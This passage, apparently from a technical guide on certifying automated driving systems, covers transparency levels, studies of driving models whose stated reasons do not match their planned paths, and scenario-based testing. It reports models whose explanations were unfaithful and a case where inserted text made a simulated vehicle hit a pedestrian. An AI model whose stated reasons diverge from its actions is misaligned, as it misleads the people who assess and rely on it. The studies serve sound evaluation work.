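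Logs are part of the investigators' scale, but an assessor needs them just as much. In the recorded cut-in, it was unclear whether the road or the ADS itself had limited the braking. A video of the scene (investigators' level 1) might show rain but not how much braking the ADS commanded. A log of actuator outputs (level 2) would record that command.

To answer some questions, an assessor needs access to the system's reasons as well as its actions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident. The two look identical on a track. The first needs a better map or sign detector, but the second raises the question of whether the ADS should be allowed to break the speed limit.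 A record of the reasons for decisions, which the draft requires at investigators' level 4, would let an assessor tell them apart.

By re-running the developer's simulations, an assessor can check that the reported results are genuine and include any failures. But re-running them also repeats any error in the simulator, so the main benefit of having the materials is being able to change them, for instance by lowering the tyre grip to find the value at which the ADS begins to have collisions.

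### Specifying the levels for a driverless shuttle

The draft sets out two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment grades a system that already exists. Winfield and colleagues apply it to a fictional robot teddy bear, citing a piece of evidence for each level they award, such as a toy-safety certificate. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels before or during design. In their example, a fictional maker of domestic vacuum cleaners wants to sell one to hospitals. The company visits hospitals, writes the transparency specification, then drafts a product specification and submits it to an ethical risk assessment. It repeats the cycle until the product is feasible and deals with the risks.

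The cleaner needs levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, 3 for certifiers, 3 for accident investigators and 4 for lawyers. Suppose a developer now plans a driverless shuttle that will carry passengers between a railway station and a hospital on public roads, with staff in a control room and nobody at the wheel. Following the same method, its specification might read:

| Group | Levels required | What the developer supplies | Reason |
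|---|---|---|---|
| Users (passengers and control-room staff) | 1, 2, 3 | Manual, interactive simulation, "why did you just do that?" function | Staff must decide whether to send the shuttle on after an unexpected stop |
| Public and bystanders | 1, 2 | Clear identification as an automated vehicle; visible sensor positions; public information about stored data | Pedestrians and cyclists share the route |
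| Certification agencies | 3, plus named items from higher levels | Validation documents, simulation model, source code, training-data details, materials to repeat the tests | The shuttle carries people and depends on machine learning |
| Accident investigators | 5 | Standard-format log with decisions and reasons, and tools for viewing it | A crash could kill, and its cause may lie in a learned component |
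| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, audit trails of all three | Injured passengers may bring claims |

Winfield and colleagues recommend justifying the levels left out as well as those required. For the cleaner, they exclude levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither reason applies to the shuttle. The shuttle's specification leaves out level 4 for users because staff can already explore unfamiliar situations in the interactive simulation, and because a wrong answer to a "what would you do if" question could mislead someone who has to act on it.

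The extra items for certifiers change what the assessor can find out. For example, an assessor might want to test how an automated vehicle responds to a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van. With the cleaner's level 3, the assessor could vary the cyclist's speed and distance in a high-level model. But if that model gives the controller the cyclist's exact position, the assessor can't use it to find out how long the real cameras take to detect a half-hidden cyclist. The full test materials would let the assessor test the camera software in the same scenario. The training-data details might show that the developer had hardly any footage of partly hidden cyclists in rain, which would be a good reason to test that next.

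### What an answer to a "what if" question is worth

In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered transparency levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Their example of level 4 is a person asking a care robot what it would do if that person fell down. Language models have since made it easy to add a function that answers such questions fluently, so the difficulty is now establishing whether the answers are true.

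A developer could build level 4 in at least two ways. The ADS could run its own driving software on an internal simulation of the situation and report the result. The answer would then be the controller's own prediction, but only as good as the simulation. Alternatively, a language model could compose an answer from what it has learned about driving in general. Evidence from outside driving casts doubt on this second design. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in specified situations and concluded that what such models say about themselves is generic. A generic answer to the cut-in question, such as "brake and keep a safe distance", would describe any competent driver, so an assessor would learn nothing about this ADS from it.

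Level 4 also covers only forward hypotheticals. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025), which put questions about Peruvian driving videos to people and AI models, distinguishes these from counterfactuals by wording: a hypothetical is phrased "what would you do if?" and a counterfactual "what would you have done if?" An ADS that answers hypotheticals well may still give no useful answers about a past near miss.

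### Whether stated reasons match the driving

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images into text about the scene and a planned path for the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for instance, produces a sentence naming a manoeuvre and the reason for it, followed by a path covering 6.4 seconds. Developers often present the text as an explanation of the path.

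Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's text–path pairs by hand. In 50 of them the text was unusable, usually because it got the scene wrong, for example by describing a car in the next lane as the vehicle ahead. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes were usable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping a lane. Of the 100 usable texts, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but a path that matches its text can also be unsafe. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates do not estimate how often the problems occur in ordinary driving.

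Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report a worse result in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which the text committed the vehicle to moving left or right and noted on which side the path ended. AutoVLA, another driving model, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. That probably overstates the problem, because the end of a path is a poor guide on a bend. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the text called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin. The vehicle did move left within its lane, but the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's original heading. Some of Alpamayo's 84 apparent contradictions may be of this kind.

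Even if the text and the path agreed perfectly, the text might not have influenced the path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. When they compared two training stages of Alpamayo on 200 samples, further training often improved the path while the text stayed the same or got worse. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs in which this can happen because the text and the path are both derived from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

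To find out whether the text matters, a tester has to replace it and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber did this in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026). A model called ORION had the best agreement between words and speed, between 74% and 100% depending on the scenario and the distance. Yet its path responded to the text but not to its meaning. When the researchers shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION plan to slow down, the planned distance over three seconds still fell by 0.43 metres, compared with 0.44 for the original. A text containing only the word "depicts" cut it by 0.85 metres.

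Alpamayo 1.5 showed less agreement, but its path did respond to the meaning of its text. On an empty road, inserted text about a car ahead left the vehicle 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. This makes the text more informative but also more dangerous. When the researchers inserted text describing the road as clear, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped with its own text. The same insertion had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues regard the size of these effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo had not been trained on CARLA's artificial images. Using real footage, Manalu and colleagues found the same difference between the models. After allowing for the effect of rewording alone, reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path a fifth as much as blanking out the cameras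 did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had more effect than changing its meaning.

An assessor with black-box access, who could judge the models only by their words and behaviour, would have wrongly concluded that ORION was the model whose explanations were reliable. The researchers found otherwise by inserting text between the reasoning and the path, which they could do because the developers had released the models' weights.

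Two further studies come closer to the assessor's "what if" question because they change the situation and examine both the text and the path. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a falling cyclist or an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane, to 66 German road scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text and path both responded appropriately, and for the same reason, in 4.6% of cases. A planner they had trained for consistency did so in 7.6%, or five scenes. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's text said to yield, but its path steered without slowing down. The edited images were unlike anything in the models' training, and another AI model did the scoring, so the percentages are weak evidence about real hazards. The study still shows that the path can fail to match the text even when the text is right about the hazard.

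*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes, including what would happen if a light turned red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The study also tested the paths the models planned under the changed conditions. Across models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy on the paths. With so few models, only a strong correlation would have been detectable, so this result alone is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. The path errors are more informative, because most models either over-reacted to the imagined change or planned the same path as before.

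### Checking an answer by running the scenario

Suppose the assessor asks the ADS what it would do if a car cut in 12 metres ahead, and the answer is that it would brake and stay in its lane. The question leaves out the speeds and the road surface, so the assessor has to specify them before testing the answer. The assessor also writes down, before the run, what the answer predicts in measurable terms, such as braking within half a second and no wheel crossing the lane marking, so that a vague answer can't be reinterpreted to fit the result.

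The assessor then runs the scenario in a closed loop with the software version that produced the answer. At the speeds of the recorded cut-in, the vehicle brakes and stays in its lane on both dry and wet roads, but it hits the other car on the wet road and stays clear of it on the dry one. The answer was true but did not distinguish a safe outcome from a collision, so the assessor should also ask whether the ADS predicts that it will avoid contact, and on which surface.

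If the answer includes a reason, the assessor can test it by removing the stated cause. An ADS that says it would brake because a car is cutting in should not brake when the simulation leaves that car out. Manalu and colleagues did the equivalent by erasing objects from camera images. The new text consistently dropped the erased object, but the path did not always follow the new text. The assessor can also usefully vary things the answer does not mention. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier planners whose paths hardly changed when the camera images were badly corrupted but changed a great deal with the vehicle's own speed. For such a planner, an explanation that cited the other car would be wrong. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites the opposite problem in an earlier Alpamayo version, where small changes to the image altered its actions, up to the point of collision, but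 not its stated reasons.

The same conversion works for an expert's questions about a past event. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes questions such as "What if the car had driven more slowly?" or "What if the pedestrian had been visible earlier?" and turns each into a run of a mathematical model of the system. The paper notes that this puts a heavy burden on the expert, who has to think of the questions.

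One matching answer is weak evidence, because the assessor may have picked an easy question. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles without a fatal crash also works for answers without a mismatch. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of answers match the vehicle's behaviour, the assessor needs 59 matches in a row (ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), rounded up) on questions drawn at random from the ODD. If one answer fails, the assessor needs 92 matches out of 93. That many tests are practical in simulation but hardly feasible on a track, which is another reason why the assessor's access to a simulator matters. The result also holds only for the mix of questions drawn, so 59 easy questions about lane keeping would not reveal the trouble that Alpamayo had with lane changes.

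Software can do some of the comparing. Yu and colleagues built monitors in which a language model checks whether a path carries out the stated manoeuvre. The best version, which also received lane positions, flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of 91 safe ones. These error rates are too high for judging the vehicle, but low enough for choosing which of several thousand simulated runs a person should look at.

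### Objections to the standard

Winfield and colleagues worry that explanations cause overconfidence. They cite a study in which explanation tools left people too confident in a model, and they mention automation bias, the habit of trusting automated systems more than they deserve. Assessors are susceptible too, because the 59 runs feel unnecessary when a system gives a sensible reply to every question. This is a reason not to treat answers as evidence of safety, but it is no reason to withhold logs and simulators, which let the assessor detect wrong answers. The risk is greater for the shuttle's control-room staff, who will hear an explanation after an unexpected stop and have no time to test it.

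Access also conflicts with security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Secrecy is often a system's first line of defence, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who has the source code of an ADS can look for ways to attack it. Logs may show the faces of passers-by. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* calls for developers to back up evidence that a system works correctly with explanations of its decisions, while keeping their rights over sensitive algorithms and trade secrets. Part of this conflict is avoidable. IEEE 7001 grades disclosure to each group separately, so source code shown to a certifier need not reach the public. The developer could let the assessor work with the code on the developer's premises, or supply a simulation model that the assessor can run but not read. In the second case, the assessor cannot see whether the model contains the same software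 as the vehicle, and has to compare the model's behaviour with the vehicle's on a track.

The standard does not explain how to build the features it asks for, as Winfield and colleagues concede. They add that some of the higher levels called for techniques that were not ready in 2021. They intended it as an umbrella standard, with later versions for particular fields such as autonomous vehicles, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, offers a taxonomy of what developers can disclose about an AI system. According to iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), this includes access to internal elements and validation metrics. The taxonomy could help in drawing up the list of items for the shuttle, though it does not ensure that an explanation is accurate.

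Leaving the method open has an advantage, since a standard that prescribed the techniques of 2021 would already be out of date. At level 4 it becomes a weakness, because a simulation of the real controller and a language model's guess would both count as a "what would you do if" function. However, the draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, and Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information cannot comply. On that basis, an assessor can reasonably refuse to award level 4 until the answers have matched what the system did in the runs.

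## Choosing and describing the scenarios

Testers usually look first for situations that could end in harm. They then describe each one in increasing detail until a simulator or a test driver can carry it out.

### Finding dangerous situations

Engineers, drivers and safety specialists can begin by working through a list of prompts together. Chemical engineers use such lists in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), going through a plant pipe by pipe and asking what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. A team studying an ADS can do the same with one function, such as braking for a vehicle ahead. The question "What if the ADS brakes too late?" leads to the cut-in, where time is short. "What if it brakes for something that isn't there?" leads to a less obvious test, in which a car drifts towards the lane marking and back again, the ADS brakes hard, and the vehicle behind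 runs into the ADS vehicle.

The prompts need little preparation, but the results depend on who takes part. A team that examines one function at a time can also miss a danger that arises when two functions interact, even if each works as designed.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is more formal. It treats accidents as a problem of control rather than of failure, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, so it can uncover dangers in a system with no broken parts. For the cut-in, its four steps might run as follows:

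1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as being too close to the car ahead to avoid it.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. The ADS sends commands to the brakes, the brakes slow the vehicle, and the sensors report the new gap.
3. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it, mistime it or end it too soon. Starting to brake a full second after the other car has entered the lane would be an unsafe control action.
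4. The analyst looks for ways in which a loss could come about. The controller may issue an unsafe command, often because its picture of the traffic is wrong, or it may issue a safe command that the vehicle does not carry out properly.

In the cut-in, the ADS might assume that the other car will stay in its own lane. Or it might command braking of 8 m/s² and get only 5 m/s² because the road is wet, which is one of the two explanations for the braking in the recorded event. A tester who started from the words "a car cuts in" might never have thought to vary the road surface.

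*UniSTPA* (2025) cites a method by Khastgir and colleagues that extends STPA to produce test scenarios for an ADS. It also notes that most STPA studies of automated driving have analysed particular modules of conventional systems. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, which leaves the analyst fewer internal commands to examine in step 3.

ISO 21448 deals with weaknesses that involve no malfunction. For these, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a simple way to build a test scenario. The tester combines a triggering condition, such as spray that hides a car from the camera, with an operational situation, such as motorway traffic in which a slower car changes lanes.

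### From a sentence to a runnable case

Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, distinguish four stages of description, which they trace to the German research project PEGASUS. Each stage narrows down the one before:

| Stage | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the lane of the tested vehicle, a short way ahead of it |
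| Abstract | The same situation as formal conditions that software can check | At the start, the other car is one lane to the right, ahead and slower. At the end, it is in the lane where the tested vehicle started. No third vehicle is between them |
| Logical | Parameters with values or ranges | Tested vehicle at 25 m/s, other car at 15 m/s, gap 5 to 60 m, sideways speed 0.5 to 3 m/s, road surface from wet to dry |
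| Concrete | A single value for every parameter | As above, with a gap of 12 m, a sideways speed of 1 m/s and a wet road that allows 5 m/s² of braking |

Two testers can agree on this table and still run different tests, because "gap" can be measured at different moments. In this table, it is the distance between the vehicles when the other car crosses the lane marking. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) defines it as the distance at the start of the manoeuvre. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.8 metres from the marking. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, it reaches the marking in 0.8 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 8 metres. The 12-metre cut-in would therefore be a 20-metre cut-in under the Japanese definition.

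The choice of description language also depends on the stage. OpenSCENARIO XML, an industry format, describes concrete scenarios, and Scenic, a research language, lets the tester attach probabilities to the values. According to Bartocci and colleagues, both require the tester to specify in detail how the scenario runs. OpenSCENARIO DSL works at the abstract stage. The tester states what must be true at the start and end of each manoeuvre, so one short description can cover a great many runs.

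Software still has to find runs that fit the text. Bartocci and colleagues built an open-source tool, ROADLOGIC, to do this. It translates the text into a network of conditions, uses a logic solver to find a rough sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies them, and passes the sequence to a motion planner that works out drivable paths. A monitor then checks the finished simulation against the original text. In their evaluation, the tool produced, within minutes, realistic simulations that matched the specification.

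ROADLOGIC assumes that every vehicle starts from a standstill, so a cut-in at 25 metres per second would need a long run-up. It also uses a monitor to keep only the simulations that match the scenario text. If the text requires the other car to finish in the same lane as the tested vehicle, a run in which the ADS swerves into another lane is discarded, even though an assessor would want to see it. The abstract version in the table therefore refers to the lane where the tested vehicle started.

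### Counting the concrete cases

The easiest way to turn a logical scenario into concrete ones is to divide each range into steps and run every combination in the resulting grid. The grid represents wet and dry roads by the hardest braking that the tyres can deliver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association takes 0.3 as the lowest friction coefficient at which a vehicle remains controllable, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared.

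| Parameter | Range | Step | Values | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5–60 m | 1 m | 56 | 56 |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 6 | 336 |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 3–8 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 6 | 2,016 |
| Forward speed of the other car, if it varies too | 14–24 m/s | 1 m/s | 11 | 22,176 |

The 2,016 cases with three parameters would take 336 hours on a track at ten minutes a run. A simulator can run all 22,176, but halving every step raises the number to about 282,000, and the grid still covers only two vehicles on a straight road in daylight. With a coarser grid of 5-metre steps, the tester would go from 10 metres to 15 and never run the 12-metre case.

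The Japanese association runs fewer tests by concentrating on the boundary between cut-ins that a careful driver could avoid and those they could not ("Deciding what counts as a pass" explains how to find it). For approval of lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation No. 157, it tests gaps at the boundary and 1 and 2 metres beyond it, varying the sideways speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second. It then tests gaps 10 and 30 metres beyond the boundary and about 5 metres short of it, in steps of 0.5 metres per second. This takes at most 108 runs for each pair of forward speeds, compared with 1,830 for a full grid at the finer steps.

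The saving depends on the assumption that any failures of the ADS occur near the limit of what a careful driver can handle. An ADS whose camera loses track of cars at one particular distance might fail well away from that limit, between the sampled gaps. Automated search, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, can look for such failures (see "Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur").

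### Where scenarios come from

No single source supplies both a complete list of situations and realistic values for them:

| Source | What it supplies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Situations that nobody has recorded, in an orderly scheme | Realistic values and frequencies; anything the experts did not think of |
| Crash records | Events that did cause harm | Near misses; failures that have not yet led to a crash |
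| Traffic recordings | Speeds, gaps and combinations that real drivers produce | Rare events; road grip; the reasons for sensor errors |
| Shared databases | More countries, roads and weather than one collection offers | Consistent formats; whatever all the contributors failed to record |
| Generative models | Many variations quickly, including from a written request | Realism, which someone has to check; situations scarce in the training data |

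The Japanese framework is an unusually thorough example of using expert knowledge. It divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and identifies what could disturb each: something that hides or distorts what the sensors receive, another road user's behaviour, or a force on the vehicle such as a crosswind. For disturbances caused by other vehicles, it combines four kinds of road, three manoeuvres of the tested vehicle, and the positions and movements of the nearby vehicle. This produces 58 feasible combinations, and the motorway cut-in is number 4.

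The association argues that a catalogue built from recordings can never be guaranteed to cover events nobody has recorded, whereas one built from physical principles is finite. However, only the general types in such a catalogue are finite. The association's 58 combinations cover encounters with one other vehicle, or in a few cases two, and more complex traffic requires a separate annex. The association also compares its scheme with crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. This kind of comparison can reveal a missing type but cannot prove that the list is complete.

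Recordings are better for setting the ranges. The association finds cut-ins in Japanese motorway data by looking for a slower car within 100 metres that moves over from the next lane in one continuous sideways movement, with no vehicle in between. In these data, the closing speed varied with the gap and with the speed of the vehicle behind, while the sideways speed was nearly independent of both. The association therefore estimates how often each combination occurs and treats those above a chosen frequency as reasonably foreseeable. A driver who starts to move over, hesitates and then continues might not meet the requirement for a continuous movement, so hesitant cut-ins could be missing from the ranges, although they may be the hardest for an ADS to predict.

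Even large recordings contain few cut-ins. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) analyses highD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. Of about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories, 2,992 (1.3%) were cut-ins.

Pooling scenario collections helps testers find rare scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four scenario databases: Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Organisations usually collect scenarios in a limited area and store them in their own formats, so the EU-funded SUNRISE project developed a "federation layer", software that lets a user query several databases from one place. A successor project, SYNERGIES, is adding quality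 measures and a record of each search, so that others can reconstruct how a tester selected scenarios.

In principle, generative models can create scenarios that no database contains. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in which researchers used language models, image generators and similar tools to create scenarios, alter existing ones or reconstruct them from reports. The results were often impressive, but common problems included poor outputs and weak performance on situations that were scarce in the training data, which are largely the situations testers need the models for. The models have improved since the survey's literature search in April 2025, but the driving world models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 could still delete a cutting-in car from the scene. Generated scenarios are useful suggestions,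 but testers still need to check that the speeds, gaps and paths are physically possible before counting a failure against the ADS.

### The ISO 34502 method

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out how to organise the choice and description of scenarios in ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022). The standard applies to motorways and other limited-access roads. It excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between vehicle and user, so it does not cover a passenger who grabs the steering wheel.

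The tester first sets safety test objectives. An objective may be a maximum rate for an unwanted behaviour, or a requirement to avoid every accident that a reference driver would avoid. The tester then defines the relevant scenario space, meaning the situations that the ADS could face, and looks for risk factors within it. A risk factor is anything in a scenario that makes harm more likely or more severe. In the cut-in, a short gap and a wet road are risk factors.

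Under ISO 34502, a scenario is critical if it has at least one risk factor. The EU uses the word more narrowly, for very unlikely conditions or exposed weaknesses, so a cut-in at 40 metres in drizzle could be critical under ISO 34502 but not under the EU definition. The tester adds scenarios to cover the rest of the scenario space, where unknown hazards may lie, then sets the values and assigns each case to a simulator, a track or a public road. After the runs, the tester evaluates the results against the objectives and may return to an earlier step if there are new findings.

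ISO recommends analysing hazards from two directions, starting from the traffic and starting from the system. The standard itself mostly starts from the traffic and considers only general physical limits of the vehicle, such as a sensor's field of view, so a regulator can use the same scenario catalogue for several manufacturers. But the catalogue does not account for how a particular system was built. A tester who starts from the system, as in STPA, is more likely to discover, for example, that one developer's camera software tends to overlook white lorries, and can then add the resulting scenarios to the catalogue.

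### Matching scenarios to the ODD and measuring coverage

Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe how to turn the UN's general approach into a working procedure. The tester writes down the ODD and the requirements on the ADS, searches the databases for matching scenarios, and turns them into test scenarios. The selection should include both common and challenging situations, because the tests have to show how the ADS performs across its whole ODD.

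Tags make it practical to match scenarios to an ODD, because a standard list of scenario labels (ISO 34504) corresponds to the terms a developer can use to describe the ODD (ISO 34503). A cut-in, for example, might be tagged "motorway", "rain" and "lorry ahead". This scenario is relevant to an ODD that covers motorways in rain but excludes snow. For the same ODD, a cut-in on snow is relevant only if the assessor wants to see what happens at or beyond the boundary.

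De Gelder and colleagues use the same tags to measure coverage. Write L for the set of tags, C for the set of scenario categories, N(l, c) for the number of scenarios in category c that carry tag l, and n for the number wanted of each. Then

coverage = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(l, c)),

where |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories and the sum runs over every pairing. Suppose a tester wants 10 cut-ins for each of the tags "dry", "wet" and "dark", and has 200, 6 and none. The coverage is (10 + 6 + 0) / 30, or 53%. The surplus of dry cut-ins does not make up for the missing dark ones, which is the main strength of the formula.

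In the highD recordings, with 18 tags and n set at 10, coverage was 100%. But those tags describe only the types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles, not weather or light, so the result doesn't measure coverage of wet cut-ins. Even if tags for weather and light were added, the formula would count each one separately. Ten wet cut-ins by day and ten dry ones at night would satisfy both "wet" and "dark" without any cut-in on a wet road at night. An assessor who cares about that combination has to give it its own tag.

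Another measure is how much of the recorded driving the categories cover. In highD, at least one of the ten categories applied about 75% of the time. For the rest, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding a category for an empty road ahead would have raised the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could also reach 100% with two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", and learn almost nothing. A low score is not always a fault either, since some pairings, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, hardly ever occur. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of tags and categories before looking at the percentage.

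### Errors in selecting scenarios

Crash data suggest that it is a mistake to test an ADS only on extreme cases. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) examined 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation. Of these, 73% happened in clear weather and 56% while the vehicle was going straight ahead. Only about 5% happened at roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving beforehand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for the claim that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The 5% and 1.8% figures are consistent with that claim, provided that rain does not count as unusual.

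Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so these figures do not show that such conditions are especially dangerous. The share of crashes in clear weather was even higher for human drivers, at 83%. Nearly half of the 2,100 vehicles had only driver assistance, with a person responsible for supervising. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the more automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. They compared crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so the result does not measure risk per mile, but it is a reason to add low sun to the cut-in scenario.

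The same data show a weakness in the two-vehicle cut-in. In 252 of 319 rear-end crashes between a highly automated vehicle and a human-driven one, the human-driven vehicle hit the automated one from behind. Some of the automated vehicles were being driven manually at the time, but automation was on in 64% of the 252 cases. With no vehicle behind it in the test, an ADS that brakes as hard as possible for every cut-in gets a perfect score. Adding a car 15 metres behind would show how braking harder than necessary raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

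Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, sort cut-ins by the braking needed to avoid a collision. In the running example, ignoring any delay, the braking needed is 0.8 metres per second squared for a 60-metre gap, 4.2 for 12 metres and 10 for 5 metres, which is more than a dry road allows. Their test cases cover low, medium and high risk, but exclude trivial cases and those in which a collision is unavoidable. Excluding the trivial cases fits poorly with their own point about ordinary crashes, because the tests would miss an ADS that brakes sharply for a harmless cut-in at 60 metres. The second part of their method, which simulates ordinary traffic, could reveal this, but an assessor who uses only the first part should add some easy cases.

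Unavoidable collisions are worth testing too. At the 5-metre gap, instant braking on a dry road would still cut the speed difference at impact from 10 metres per second to about 4.5. The Japanese framework includes such cases to confirm that the ADS still acts to reduce the impact. Impossible cases, which no real car could produce, are different. For example, if a grid lets the other car's forward speed fall to 2 metres per second while its sideways speed stays at 3, the car would travel more sideways than forwards. Such a run provides no evidence for or against the ADS, but a pass would still inflate the number of successes.

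Testers also have to choose when the scenario starts. A careful driver who sees a car in the next lane catching up with a lorry will slow down before the car pulls out. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association leaves this anticipation out of its evaluation because it considers it a matter for competition between developers, whereas Liu and colleagues want to assess whether a vehicle avoids lingering in another driver's blind spot. Their view is more convincing for safety, but it complicates the test. If the run starts five seconds earlier, an ADS that slows down may never face a 12-metre gap, so the gap becomes a result of the test instead of a setting. An assessor can run both versions, one with the gap fixed and one with only the other driver's behaviour fixed.

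The most serious bias arises when the party under test picks the scenarios. Even an honest manufacturer may choose cases that its engineers have already thought about, and the ADS is most likely to do well in those. The manufacturer also defines the ODD. Under the Japanese framework, for example, a manufacturer whose vehicle cannot stay stable in a crosswind sets that wind speed as a boundary of the ODD. The test then excludes the scenario, although the vehicle may still meet such a wind on the road. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish the ODD from the conditions that the vehicle will actually meet, and note that nobody yet has a good measure of how well the ODD covers those conditions.

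Where the rules let the assessor choose (see "What approval rules require of scenario tests"), the assessor can reduce this bias by deciding how to select scenarios before seeing any results. For the cut-in, the assessor might agree on the ranges with the manufacturer, draw the concrete values at random after the software version is final, and disclose them only once the runs are complete.

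## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A safety case might claim that an ADS avoids every cut-in collision that a competent driver would avoid. A single collision in a fair test refutes that claim, however unusual the situation. The safety case might instead claim that the ADS has fewer than one cut-in collision per stated number of miles. One collision in a test is little evidence about that rate, because the assessor also needs to know how often the same situation arises in real traffic.

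A method that is good at finding failures can be useless for estimating how often they occur, and vice versa. An efficient search mostly tests situations that rarely occur, so its failure count greatly overstates the danger on the road. A random sample of ordinary traffic can give an accurate failure rate but miss a rare fault that the developer could easily have corrected.

### Guided search for failures

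In a guided search, software uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It needs a score for how close each run came to a collision, such as the smallest gap or the lowest time to collision (TTC).

For example, a search might test the ADS from the recorded cut-in, which loses 4 metres to its delay and then brakes as hard as the road allows. The search starts with a 40-metre cut-in on a dry road, and the vehicle stays clear by 29.75 metres. The software shortens the gap to 25 metres and keeps the change because the margin falls to 14.75 metres. It then makes the road wet, which cuts the margin to 11 metres. Next it tries a 13-metre gap on the wet road, where the vehicle needs 14 metres, and finds a collision. A real search takes many more runs because most changes do not reduce the margin.

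If the software only ever accepts more dangerous cases, it tends to settle near the first failure and produce endless variations of it. Many methods therefore accept a safer case now and then in order to reach other parts of the range. Recent surveys cited by Song and colleagues found that testers commonly use search methods on both single modules and complete systems. ("Testing aircraft and ship controllers" covers adaptive stress testing, a related method that also takes into account how likely a failure is.)

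Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, applied such a search to Apollo 7.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, without using any knowledge of its internals. Zhou began with 143 crashes between passenger cars in a Chinese database and reconstructed the speeds and distances from video. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so the logical scenario has Apollo following a slower or braking car on a straight, dry road in daylight. It has four parameters:

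- Apollo's speed, from 9 to 16.5 metres per second
- the other car's speed, from 5.5 to 15.5 metres per second
- the distance between them, from 13.5 to 32.5 metres
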